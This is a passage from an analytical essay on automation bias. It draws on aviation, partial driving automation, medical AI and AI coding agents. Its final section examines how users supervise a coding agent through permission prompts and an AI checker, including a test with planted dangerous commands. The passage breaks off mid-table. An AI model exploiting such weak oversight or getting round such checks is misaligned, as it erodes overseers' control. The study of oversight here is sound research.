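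A second person did not help either, at least among students. Skitka had 144 students perform the simulated flight tasks alone or in pairs, with the "co-pilot" doing multiplication problems as well as monitoring. Pairs missed as many unannounced events and followed as much wrong advice as people working alone. Neither adding the word "Verify" to each of the aid's instructions nor telling students that they must verify them made a difference. Students who had omission and commission errors explained to them beforehand followed wrong advice 2.59 times out of six on average, compared with 3.84 for those with ordinary training. The explanation did not reduce missed events.

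### What pilots think about while automation flies

Stephen Casner and Jonathan Schooler (2014), in *Thoughts in Flight*, asked pilots what they were thinking about as they flew. Eighteen Boeing 747 pilots, who averaged about 11,000 flying hours, flew an approach to New York in a simulator. They had to pass two points at set altitudes, one of them also at a set speed. They could let the automation plan and manage the descent, or plan it themselves and use simpler automatic functions to carry it out. Every two minutes an experimenter asked whether they were thinking about the immediate task, about something else to do with the flight, such as planning ahead, or about something unrelated, such as dinner.

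| When the experimenter asked | Immediate task | Rest of the flight | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less automation in use | 50% | 29% | 21% |
| More automation in use | 27% | 56% | 18% |
| Missing a required altitude or speed | 50% | 43% | 7% |
| Meeting the requirements | 26% | 53% | 21% |
| Operating the automation's controls | 47% | 51% | 2% |
| Not touching the controls | 24% | 52% | 25% |

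Pilots planned more when they used more automation, as its designers had hoped, but they did not daydream more. Their minds wandered when things were going well, whatever the level of automation. This looks like sensible delegation, since the pilots seem to have saved their daydreaming for quiet moments.

A flight can seem to be going well because nobody has noticed the fault yet. Casner and Schooler also warn that pilots probably daydream more on long real flights than in a short, demanding test where they know someone is evaluating them. The percentages come from only 144 answers. The pilots chose their own level of automation, so easier moments may account for some of the differences.

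Casner and colleagues (2014) tested how well pilots could fly without automation. Their ability to scan instruments and control the aircraft was mostly intact, even when they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots who did worse at these tasks also tended to report more unrelated thoughts while automation was flying. This supports the worry about loss of skill, but suggests that the skills people need for checking are more at risk than those they need for steering.

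### Asiana Flight 214

On 6 July 2013, a Boeing 777 from Seoul hit a seawall while landing in San Francisco, and three of the 291 passengers died. The weather was clear and the aircraft was working as designed. *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214*, a summary by the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes how the crew let the aircraft become dangerously slow.

The aircraft was too high as it approached the runway. The pilot flying selected an autopilot mode to descend faster, but the aircraft was below the altitude set in the system, so it started to climb instead. The pilot then disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle, which put the autothrottle into a mode where it no longer controlled speed. The pilot flying, the instructor who was supposed to be monitoring, and a third pilot observing all missed the change.

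The airline's rules required the crew to abandon the landing if the approach was not stable at 500 feet. At that height the speed had just fallen to the correct 137 knots, which would have reassured anyone who glanced only at that number. But the engines were still idling, and the aircraft was descending at about 1,200 feet a minute instead of about 700. The crew carried on and realised at about 200 feet that they were too low and slow, but they did not try to climb away until they were below 100 feet, when the aircraft could no longer do so.

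Applied to the crash, the argument from convenience would be roughly that pilots stop watching the airspeed because watching it takes effort and the autothrottle usually controls it. Part of what the investigators found fits this explanation. They listed reliance on automation among the reasons the pilots monitored airspeed poorly, along with workload, fatigue and "expectancy", the tendency to see what one expects.

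But the crew were struggling to correct a difficult descent, not sitting idle, and this left them less attention for the speed, as the attention position would predict. They also relied on the automation to do something it was not doing. The NTSB partly blamed Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training, which had not described these systems adequately. A failure to check also cannot explain why the crew delayed after they had noticed the problem.

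Lack of practice links the crash to convenience more clearly. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, this was the pilot's first visual approach in a real 777 without electronic guidance on the angle of descent. Pilots have fewer chances to learn when their airlines routinely let automation manage approaches. ISHN's *Crew errors caused crash of Asiana Flight 214 in San Francisco* summarises the safety board's recommendations, which included more manual flying, a better low-speed warning and a review of the system's design.

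### Drivers over a month

Ordinary drivers resemble users of consumer AI more closely than pilots do. They choose the technology for their own convenience, receive little training and use it unsupervised. Several carmakers sell *partial automation*, which steers within a lane and controls speed while the driver watches the road and stays ready to take over. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, has worked with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to record how drivers behave as they get used to partial automation.

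*Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (Reagan, Teoh and colleagues, 2021) studied ten people who were given a Volvo with Pilot Assist for four weeks. The longer they used the system, the more likely they became to handle a phone or take both hands off the wheel. When they used adaptive cruise control, which manages speed but leaves the steering to the driver, they were no more disengaged than when driving manually, so the lapses came when they had no continuous task left.

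*Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed the data from those ten drivers (Group A) and added 19 more drivers. The table gives the share of highway driving time drivers spent on distracting activities such as eating, grooming or using a phone.

| Drivers | Manual, weeks 1–2 | Manual, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | Hours of Pilot Assist, first and second halves |
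|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A (10) | 12.1% | 16.8% | 5.7% | 18.8% | 1.6 and 1.0 |
| Group B (10) | 12.8% | 9.6% | 7.4% | 24.7% | 2.4 and 0.6 |
| Group C (9) | 15.2% | 18.7% | 31.8% | 33.7% | 18.0 and 7.9 |

Groups A and B closely fit the prediction that checking falls with use. At first they were less distracted with Pilot Assist than without it, as one might expect of people using an unfamiliar machine, but by the second fortnight they were more distracted with it. Group C was distracted about a third of the time from the start.

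The last column calls for caution because Group B's ten drivers used Pilot Assist for a total of only about 36 minutes in the second fortnight. The rise to 24.7% is therefore based on about nine minutes of distraction. Nearly all of it was eating, grooming and similar activities, while their use of electronics fell. Group A's rise in overall distraction was not statistically significant.

The figures for taking both hands off the wheel are similarly uncertain. The corrected version of IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020) reports that the first ten drivers became 17 times as likely to do this. In the later analysis, they did it for 6.2% of their time with Pilot Assist in the second fortnight, compared with 0.6% when driving manually. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from about 3 to 88. Group B hardly ever took both hands off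 the wheel.

Group C provides much more data, but its members did more highway driving than the other groups, their trainer had emphasised the system's benefits, and their cars had better lane-centring and more insistent warnings. Any of these differences might explain why they were distracted from the start. Drivers also chose when to switch the system on. If they saved it for easy stretches of road, some of the extra distraction may have been less dangerous than it looks.

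The table also shows that people used Pilot Assist for 28% of their highway driving in the first fortnight but only 16% in the second. This drop is evidence against the idea that they simply grew more dependent on it, though they do seem to have become less careful while using it.

### How drivers learn to satisfy a reminder

Carmakers try to keep drivers attentive with reminders that grow more insistent if the driver does not respond. *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) studied 14 people who had never used partial automation and who drove a Tesla Model 3 for a month. The car's Autopilot system measured attention by the force on the steering wheel. If it detected none, it flashed a message, then added sounds, and finally slowed the car and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

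In about 12,000 miles with Autopilot on, the drivers triggered 3,858 warnings, about one every three miles. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) reports that they had at least one hand on the wheel during about half of these warnings, but apparently weren't moving it enough. A driver who gets many warnings while holding the wheel has some reason to treat them as a nuisance.

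Between the first week and the fourth, the rate of first reminders rose by 26%, while the rate at which those reminders escalated fell by 64%. Drivers had learned how long they could do something else before they needed to nudge the wheel. Around the time of the warnings, they looked away from the road more, did more unrelated things, and took their hands off the wheel sooner after a warning stopped.

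The reminders therefore changed what drivers did, but they required only a nudge, which takes far less effort than watching the road. This is some of the best field evidence for the effort position, because the drivers' attention did not simply drift. They gave the nudge promptly, usually within three seconds, and then went back to what they were doing. Bainbridge's operators had met a similar requirement in a similar way, by writing down readings without noticing them.

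However, one driver was responsible for 12 of the 16 lockouts, and 10 of the 14 drivers were never locked out. The study also did not measure crashes, so the effect on safety is unclear. Many short lapses could be safer than a few long ones, unless they are so frequent that the driver hardly watches in between.

Nudging the steering wheel is less likely to fool a camera that tracks the driver's eyes. The Teslas had cameras facing the driver, but Autopilot did not use them to monitor attention at the time. Mueller and colleagues note that no system on the market can tell what a driver is thinking, so even a good camera would miss the daydreaming that Casner and Schooler found in pilots. IIHS rated driver monitoring poor in nearly all of the 14 cases it assessed, according to the car website Motor1.

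Another approach is to leave the driver something to do, and some systems let drivers make small steering corrections without switching the automation off. In a survey of 1,260 owners, IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* found that people with such systems were 40% to 48% less likely to say they would keep their hands off the wheel in worrying situations. This fits the result for adaptive cruise control, but the survey recorded only what people said they would do, and more careful drivers may have chosen those cars.

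### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. The automated system had failed to identify her correctly or predict her path, and its designers had not accounted for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber relied on the operator in the driver's seat to notice and brake.

NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) records that the operator had been running the car for about 19 minutes. Police found that a television programme was streaming on the operator's phone. According to TechYes (2019), investigators concluded that the operator had spent 34% of the time in the car that night looking down at the phone. The operator looked down for the last time six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it.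 The operator started to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles an hour.

At that speed a car travels about 100 metres in six seconds. SouthGATV's *Feds blame distracted test driver in Uber self-driving car death* reports that the investigators estimated an alert operator would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and avoid her. So in this case the failure to monitor probably led to Herzberg's death.

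The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor oversight of its operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. The consultancy Visual Expert finds this ranking surprising, because research shows that people become less vigilant even when they monitor a highly automated car for a short time. That is a fair criticism of the job Uber designed. But the operator spent a third of the time looking at a phone, which a lapse in vigilance does not by itself explain.

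The case also shows a limit of the 1993 flight simulation, in which people monitored well when they had nothing else to do. Outside a laboratory, people can find something else to do, as the operator did with the phone when the only task was to watch the road. Boredom may describe the motive better than laziness, but either can lead people to stop monitoring.

Uber had cameras on its operators but did not spot-check whether they were paying attention, according to a news report by Tom Krisher. After the crash, Uber improved its training, activated the car's braking systems and added a second operator.

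### Why flying became safer anyway

Airline accident rates fell over the same decades in which cockpits became more automated, which is the strongest evidence against the gloomier forms of the argument. If automation made pilots neglect their monitoring, and neglect led to disaster, one might have expected accident rates to rise. Even after the Asiana crash, the safety board's acting chairman, Christopher Hart, said that "automation has made aviation safer", according to AOPA, an American pilots' association.

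Pilots monitor imperfectly on ordinary flights, so good monitoring does not explain why almost all airline flights land safely. *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit* (Dismukes and Berman, 2010) covers 60 airline flights. The Flight Safety Foundation gives the totals as 899 deviations from correct procedure, 391 of them in monitoring, which is an average of more than six monitoring lapses per flight.

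One reason is that automation can prevent more errors than it causes. In Skitka's first experiment, the aid handled 88 of the 100 events correctly. Students who had it responded correctly to about 83 of those, compared with 72 for students without it. On the 12 events the aid got wrong, students who had it responded correctly to only about six, while students without it got nearly all of them right. Students with the aid therefore gained about 11 correct responses and lost about six. At those rates, the aid would have done more harm than good only if it had mishandled more than about one event in five. This calculation counts every error equally, so it would not hold if the errors automation causes were much more serious than those it prevents.

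The other reason is that airlines do not depend on one person's attention. A second pilot is specifically assigned to monitor. Both pilots regularly train and take tests in which instructors can make the automation fail. Regulators restrict when crews may use certain automatic functions, and airlines set points, like the one at 500 feet, at which a crew must abandon an unstable approach. Crews and airlines must report serious incidents, and independent investigators publish what went wrong so that others can change their training or equipment. After its crash, for instance, Asiana added straight-in visual approaches to its training.

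None of these measures is enough alone. Flight 214 had three pilots watching and a rule that should have stopped the landing, and Skitka's pairs of students did no better than individuals. But an accident usually happens only when several measures fail together. It is hard to say how much of the improvement is due to these measures and how much to automation, because engines, weather forecasting and air traffic control also improved over the same period.

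Aviation's record therefore gives little reassurance about automation that people use without such support. Partial automation in cars is a closer comparison, because drivers have no co-pilot or recurrent training and may hear about a dangerous fault only if it makes the news. Its record is less impressive. In 2020 IIHS reported signs that adaptive cruise control might make driving safer, but field tests and insurance claims had not shown a similar benefit from adding lane-centring.

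## Evidence from medicine

Most of the evidence on drivers shows where they looked rather than what they missed. Medicine allows a more direct measure because researchers can often establish the right diagnosis, then count how many decisions a computer improved and how many it made worse.

### Right answers turned wrong

Kate Goddard and two colleagues reviewed the early research in 2012, when programs that advised doctors were much simpler than today's AI. They screened nearly 14,000 papers and kept 74 studies from medicine, aviation and other fields. Goddard regards a *negative consultation* as the clearest sign of automation bias. In a negative consultation, a clinician has the right answer but switches to a wrong one after consulting the computer.

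In four medical studies, clinicians using a computer's advice changed a right answer to a wrong one in 6% to 11% of cases. They could still benefit from the computer overall. In one of the studies, they corrected a wrong diagnosis in 12% of cases and abandoned a right one in 6%. In another, the share of correct answers rose from 29% to 50%, although clinicians changed 7% of their answers from right to wrong.

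Goddard also pooled four experiments that compared clinicians who saw wrong computer output with clinicians who did not. Three were on reading heart traces and one was on checking drug orders. Clinicians who saw the wrong output made the corresponding mistake 54% of the time, compared with 42% for the others. After weighting the experiments, Goddard put the relative increase in risk at 26% (95% confidence interval 11% to 44%). Wrong advice therefore causes some errors, but most of the clinicians who made the same mistake as the computer would probably have made it anyway.

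Some studies in the review found no automation bias. In one, this was probably because the program's false alarms looked unlike the mistakes people make, so readers could easily dismiss them.

A more recent experiment found a similar rate of spoiled answers. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts, more than half of them with over 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, the experts judged the same images again with an AI's estimates on the screen. The estimates came from a real AI system and were very accurate for about half of the images but often far off for the rest.

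With the AI, the experts' average error fell from about 14.4 percentage points to 12.0. Doctors use these estimates to decide whether a sample contains enough tumour for a genetic test, so Rosbach and colleagues also checked whether each estimate fell on the right side of a 25% threshold. In 67 of the 560 judgements made with the AI, the expert's estimate moved across the threshold to agree with the AI's. Of these changes, 29 corrected a wrong answer and 38 turned a right answer into a wrong one.

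Both results can be true because the experts gave the AI's figure nearly as much weight as their own earlier estimate. Averaging two imperfect estimates usually reduces the error, so this was fairly sensible. But if an expert correctly estimates 20% and the AI estimates 40%, the average is 30%. That is only ten points too high, yet it puts the sample on the wrong side of the threshold. The genetic test may then miss a mutation, and the patient may get the wrong treatment.

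The gap between 38 and 29 is small enough to be due to chance. Even without any AI, some experts would have changed their minds after two weeks, and there was no comparison group to show how many. The 560 judgements include all those where the AI was right, so the 7% rate (38 out of 560) doesn't measure how often experts caught the AI's errors.

Rosbach and colleagues also tested time pressure, by giving the experts ten seconds for half of the images. The experts then relied on the AI somewhat more, as expected under the attention position, scoring 0.54 instead of 0.48 on a scale from ignoring it to adopting its answer. But they spoiled 19 right answers both with the countdown and without it. The spoiled answers were further from the truth under time pressure (28 points compared with 19), though with so few cases this could easily be chance.

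### Radiologists and deliberate errors

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known experiment on automation bias in radiology. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. They believed that a new AI product had suggested a rating for each mammogram, but the researchers had chosen which suggestions would be wrong. The first ten were all correct, to establish the AI's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, gives the results.

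| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These falls are much larger than those in Goddard's review, partly because they compare good advice with bad advice, whereas Goddard compared bad advice with none. A radiologist who would be right 60% of the time alone might be right 80% of the time with good advice and 20% with bad. The table would show a fall of 60 points, although bad advice lowered the radiologist's own accuracy by only 40. The researchers also put mistakes in the advice deliberately and often, so the figures are weak evidence of how often radiologists go wrong with a real product.

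All the radiologists had the same images and the same AI suggestions, and looking was no more work for the beginners than for the experts. The three groups did about equally well when the suggestion was right, but the beginners did worse than the experts when it was wrong. This suggests that the beginners were less able to recognise the AI's errors, or less willing to back their own judgement.

Experience also helped in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, in which nine doctors read brain scans with and without an AI that sometimes flagged harmless features. Inexperienced readers rated the scans with these false flags as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only seven of 30 with it. Very experienced readers rated them as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings both times. Three doctors in each group is too few to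 show that experts are immune to automation bias, and the experts in Dratsch's study were affected by it.

According to Goddard's review, inexperienced users also tend to gain the most from decision support. A hospital that gave AI only to its experts would avoid many of the errors AI causes but miss much of the benefit.

### Nurses and misleading predictions

The engineers Dane Morey, Michael Rayo and David Woods argue that hospitals should test people and AI together, both on cases the AI handles well and on those it handles badly. They call this Joint Activity Testing. In *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings* (2025), they tried it with 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses, who each reviewed ten past intensive care cases and rated their concern for each patient from 0 to 10.

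*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) describes a study in which all participants saw a patient's vital signs and laboratory results. Some also saw an AI's estimate of how likely the patient was to need emergency care, some saw AI notes highlighting relevant data, and some saw both. Compared with working without AI, participants did 53% to 67% better when the AI's predictions were at their best and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading.

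The researchers measured how well people separated emergencies from other cases, so a fall can exceed 100%. Suppose people without AI give emergencies an average concern rating of 7 and other cases a 3. A result 50% better would widen that gap from four points to six, and a result 100% worse would close it. At 120% worse, people would be slightly more concerned about the other cases than about the emergencies.

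The harm was greatest on cases that nurses without AI found easy. The data that made these cases easy was still on the screen, but the AI's notes did little to bring people's attention back to it. Rayo said the prediction, shown as a solid red bar, "swept everything else away" (Ohio State University, *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings*, 2025).

Morey and colleagues conclude that the participants were neither making too little effort nor consciously leaving the decision to the AI, because they did not reliably recognise when it was wrong. This doesn't quite follow, since someone who had barely looked at the data would also miss its errors. Participants without AI managed to read the same data, so checking cannot have been too hard. Deference to the prediction seems a likely cause of the missed errors, as it was among the Greek teachers.

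These results also qualify the finding from the maze experiments that a good explanation reduces over-reliance. A wrong medical explanation can sound plausible, whereas a maze route that goes through a wall is obviously wrong. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 111 novice medical students, in which misleading AI explanations reduced accuracy and correct ones gave no significant improvement over no explanation.

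### When the AI gets worse

The AI in these experiments was about as reliable at the end as at the beginning, apart from Dratsch's ten correct suggestions. Real systems can become less reliable, for example when a hospital buys a new scanner. A person who has sensibly cut back on checking then needs to notice the change and resume checking.

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (npj Digital Medicine, November 2026) reports a randomised trial of whether doctors notice when a diagnostic AI gets worse. According to Neely's *A human in the loop is not a control* (2026), 48 physicians classified heart sounds with the help of an AI whose reliability the researchers lowered from 90% to 60%, then 50%, and finally 0%. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Only six of them (12.5%) volunteered that the system had got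 worse, and 37.5% said so when the researchers asked directly.

The accuracy figures are less damning than they look. In the last block the AI was always wrong, so physicians who were right 58% of the time must have rejected more than half of its answers. The fall from 81% reflects both the loss of good advice and the harm from bad advice, and separating the two would require knowing how accurate the physicians were without AI. The last block may also have been harder regardless of the AI's advice, because the researchers deliberately mismatched the sounds and the visual display.

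Physicians rarely concluded that the AI had failed, even though they overruled it this often. Perhaps they treated each disagreement as a difficult case. A doctor who does not learn the right answers has little other evidence that the AI is failing, but a hospital that collects thousands of decisions can see that disagreements are rising. The trial report therefore recommends organisation-level monitoring.

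The trial also tested a form of cognitive forcing by having one group of physicians form their own view before they saw the AI's answer. This did not improve their performance. In the last block they were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. It's hard to see why thinking first would make people more vulnerable to an AI that is always wrong. With only 48 physicians, the difference may not be reliable, but the result does count against expecting a large benefit from cognitive forcing.

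Neely also notes that the physicians performed a single task in a laboratory, that 38% of them were still in training, and that most systems fail less abruptly than the one tested. But an abrupt failure should be easier to notice than a gradual one, so this last difference is little reason to expect physicians to catch more failures in practice.

### Colonoscopy and loss of skill

The argument that AI erodes the abilities people need for checking relies heavily on one medical study. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspected adenomas on the screen as the camera moves. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when doctors get used to this help and then work without it.

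Digital Health's *AI assistance may lead to loss of skills in health professionals* describes a study of 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres. After the centres introduced AI, the endoscopists carried out some colonoscopies with it and some without. The researchers compared the ones without AI to those from before its introduction. The endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients before AI was introduced (28.4%) and in 145 of 648 patients examined afterwards without AI (22.4%), according to The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists*.

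That is a fall of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The fall remained after researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex (odds ratio 0.69), HMP Global Learning Network reports. But the study was observational, and something else may have changed at the same time. Patients in the later period may have had fewer adenomas for reasons other than age and sex, or the endoscopists may have been busier.

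Such a change is more plausible because detection was also lower in the later period when the endoscopists used AI. They found adenomas in 25.3% of those patients, compared with 28.4% of patients before they had AI. Trials have repeatedly found that AI raises detection, so either the endoscopists had lost so much skill within months that AI could not make up for it, or part of the fall had nothing to do with AI. A trial could settle this by randomly assigning only some endoscopists to use AI, then testing both groups without it some months later.

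Even if AI caused the whole fall, the endoscopists may not have lost skill. They had years of experience, and may have kept their ability but used it less carefully once they thought of unaided colonoscopy as the exception. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) discusses a possible mechanism involving gaze, in which someone used to the AI marking each growth searches less of the screen themselves. A changed habit of looking might be easier to reverse than a lost skill.

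Later evidence has not settled the matter. Another group of endoscopists followed detection over a longer period and saw no sign of lost skill, but their study was also observational, and they agreed that larger and longer studies were needed. Calafiore (2026), in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, reports on more than 334,000 colonoscopies at American veterans' hospitals, where AI increased detection among both weaker and stronger endoscopists. This is good for patients whose doctors are using the AI, but it does not show how well those doctors would perform without it.

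One of the Polish study's authors also raised the possibility that earlier trials had overstated the benefit of AI. If the doctors in those trials were already used to AI, they may have done worse than usual when working without it in the comparison group.

### The Swedish screening trial

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from MASAI, a randomised trial of breast screening in more than 105,000 women in Sweden, led by the radiologist Kristina Lång. Under the standard procedure, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, the AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read those that scored 10, and one read the rest. The radiologists could see the score and, on higher-scoring mammograms, the areas the AI found suspicious.

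This reduced the number of readings by 44%. The radiologists in the AI group still found more cancers, 6.4 per thousand women compared with 5.0, with almost no increase in false alarms. Finding more cancers is not always a benefit, because some would never have caused harm. A better test is the number of *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose between screenings, often because the earlier screening missed them. There were 1.55 per thousand women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other. The difference could be chance, but the results make it unlikely that AI raised the rate by more than about a fifth.

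So people did much less checking and patients were no worse off, as defenders of sensible delegation would expect. The details matter because the programme itself chose which mammograms got less attention and did not leave that to tired radiologists. It removed the second reading where cancer was least likely, kept it where cancer was most likely, and had at least one person look at every image.

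MASAI is consistent with Dratsch's experiment. The radiologists in that experiment got wrong suggestions on 30% of the mammograms after the first ten, whereas the AI in MASAI was good enough that its benefits could outweigh any automation bias it caused. The trial's main results do not measure how many of the AI's mistakes the radiologists caught.

### How a better average can hide missed errors

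AI could improve overall results even as doctors become much worse at catching its errors. Suppose 1,000 patients have a tumour, and doctors working alone find 800. An AI flags 900 and misses 100. Doctors who use it confirm nearly all of the tumours it flags, but they search less carefully when it flags nothing.

| | Found among the 900 the AI flags | Found among the 100 the AI misses | Total found |
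|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors alone | 730 | 70 | 800 |
| Doctors with AI, searching less | 882 | 30 | 912 |
| Doctors with AI, searching as before | 882 | 70 | 952 |

With the AI, doctors find 112 more tumours, so a trial would rightly count it as a success. But they now catch only 30% of the tumours the AI misses, down from 70%, so 40 patients go undiagnosed whose tumours a doctor working alone would have found. To discover this, the hospital would have to look separately at the cases the AI got wrong, as Morey and colleagues recommend, and not just at its overall detection rate.

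Whether those 40 missed tumours amount to complacency depends, as before, on how much of the doctors' time it would take to find them.

The lower catch rate also puts patients at greater risk if the AI gets worse. Suppose it is less accurate on images from a new scanner and flags only 600 of the 1,000 tumours. Doctors who keep working the same way will find 98% of those and 30% of the rest, or 708 in total, fewer than the 800 they would have found alone. If the AI flags less than about 74% of tumours, the hospital would do better to switch it off, provided that somebody has noticed the decline and the doctors can still find 800 without it.

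## Evidence from software and AI agents

Companies that sell AI coding agents can use their software to record every time a user approves, refuses or interrupts an action, whereas a hospital has to run a study to find out how well its doctors catch an AI's mistakes. The companies' records cover hundreds of thousands of people doing ordinary work over many months. They are good evidence of how users behave, but they seldom show which mistakes users missed.

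### How a coding agent asks for permission

Claude Code, the agent Lee was testing, has a Manual mode that shows a permission prompt before most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network. Anthropic's documentation lists several other modes, each with a different trade-off "between convenience and oversight".

| Mode | What the agent can do without asking | Who or what checks the rest |
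|---|---|---|
| Manual | Little beyond reading files | The user approves each action |
| Accept edits | Edit, move and delete files in the project folder | The user approves other actions |
| Plan | Explore the project and write a plan | The user approves the plan before any editing starts |
| Auto | Most actions | A second AI model reviews riskier actions and can block them |
| Bypass | Almost everything | Almost nobody |

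Users can switch between most modes by pressing two keys. They can also write standing rules that approve certain commands in advance. Some permission prompts include the option "Yes, and switch to auto mode", so a user can stop nearly all future prompts with no more work than answering one.

Until August 2026, new sessions started in Manual mode unless the user had changed the settings. Anthropic then made auto mode the default for individual and team subscribers, and later for everyone else who uses the agent interactively. Most of the figures below come from before the change, when people had to opt out of the prompts.

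### More automatic approval, more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that as people gain experience with Claude Code, they use full automatic approval more often but also interrupt the agent more. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions this had risen to over 40%. People with about ten sessions interrupted about 5% of turns (the stretch of work between a user's instruction and the agent's next stop), while more experienced users interrupted about 9%.

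The rise in automatic approval looks like the decline in checking expected from the argument from convenience. It was gradual, which fits with people caring less about the prompts as they got used to the agent. Anthropic instead interprets the rise as a change of strategy, in which new users approve each action in advance and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

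Some of the rise in interruptions could come from greater use of automatic approval, since users who don't see prompts have to interrupt to stop an action they could otherwise have refused. For this to explain the whole rise, as the share of sessions with automatic approval grew from 20% to 40%, users at every level of experience would have to interrupt about 21% of turns in those sessions and only 1% in the others, which is unlikely. So experienced users probably interrupt more even within the same mode. They may be watching more closely or, as Anthropic acknowledges, giving the agent harder tasks.

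Many interruptions also have little to do with catching errors. Anthropic had its AI model sort 500,000 interruptions by cause. Most often, in 32% of cases, users interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 14%, users had all the help they needed or wanted to take the next step themselves. If these shares hold for experienced users, they interrupt to correct the agent or give it missing information in about 3% of turns.

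None of this shows how many errors users missed. People who reach 750 sessions liked the agent enough to keep using it, and they may have been more willing to trust it from the start. To tell neglect from a change of strategy, researchers would need to plant errors in the agent's work for new and experienced users, with and without prompts, and compare how often users catch them.

Other results in the study are more consistent with sensible delegation. Between August and December 2025, Anthropic's staff went from intervening an average of 5.4 times per session to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic also sampled actions by agents that its customers had built, and only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. Users could therefore have undone most mistakes, provided they noticed them.

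But people were involved in 87% of these agents' actions on the simplest tasks and only 67% on complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. If so, people supervise individual actions least on the tasks where an early mistake can affect the most later steps.

### What users approve and what they reject

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts bypassed, and 62% of users had at some point either bypassed them or chosen "don't ask again" for commands. Nearly half of command-line users had written a standing rule to approve some commands in advance, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Many of these rules, such as those allowing any Python program, in practice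 let the agent run almost anything.

Anthropic's earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The later article argues that a 97% approval rate suggests many users are approving actions by reflex.

The approval rate alone doesn't measure how well users catch dangerous commands, because most commands are harmless and users are right to approve them. Suppose an agent asks for permission 1,000 times, and ten of the commands are dangerous. A perfect reviewer would approve 99% of them. One reviewer who approves 97% might refuse all ten dangerous commands and 20 harmless ones, while another with the same approval rate might approve all ten and refuse 30 harmless ones. Their catch rates would be 100% and zero, respectively.

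Users treated plans very differently, rejecting 39% of those the agent presented. A plan usually takes longer to read than a single command, so people who only wanted to avoid effort should have approved plans without checking them too. They seem to have put their effort where it was most likely to change the result. A user who accepts a bad plan soon has the wrong software, whereas reading a routine command usually makes no difference. Some rejections may not have involved an error, since the option for turning down a plan is "No, keep planning", and people often change their minds as a plan takes shape.

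Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports a similar division of labour across about 400,000 sessions. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it, and each instruction led to about ten actions by the agent. Experts delegated more, with about 12 actions per instruction compared with five for novices. Sessions by people with at least intermediate expertise ended in verified success 28% to 33% of the time, compared with 15% for novices.

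So the people who handed over more work also tended to get better results. But an AI model judged both expertise and success from the same transcripts, and users may have looked more expert because their sessions went well.

A good plan doesn't guarantee safe commands, so it isn't reasonable to check an agent's plans and ignore its commands. An agent following a sensible plan to tidy a database can still delete the wrong table.

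### The planted command

To measure what people miss, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company and had them work with Claude Code in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Nothing dangerous ran if a tester approved it. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The automated checker used in auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

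Anthropic also reports how often the testers and the checker disagreed, which is enough to fill in the rest of this table.

| | Checker blocked it | Checker allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
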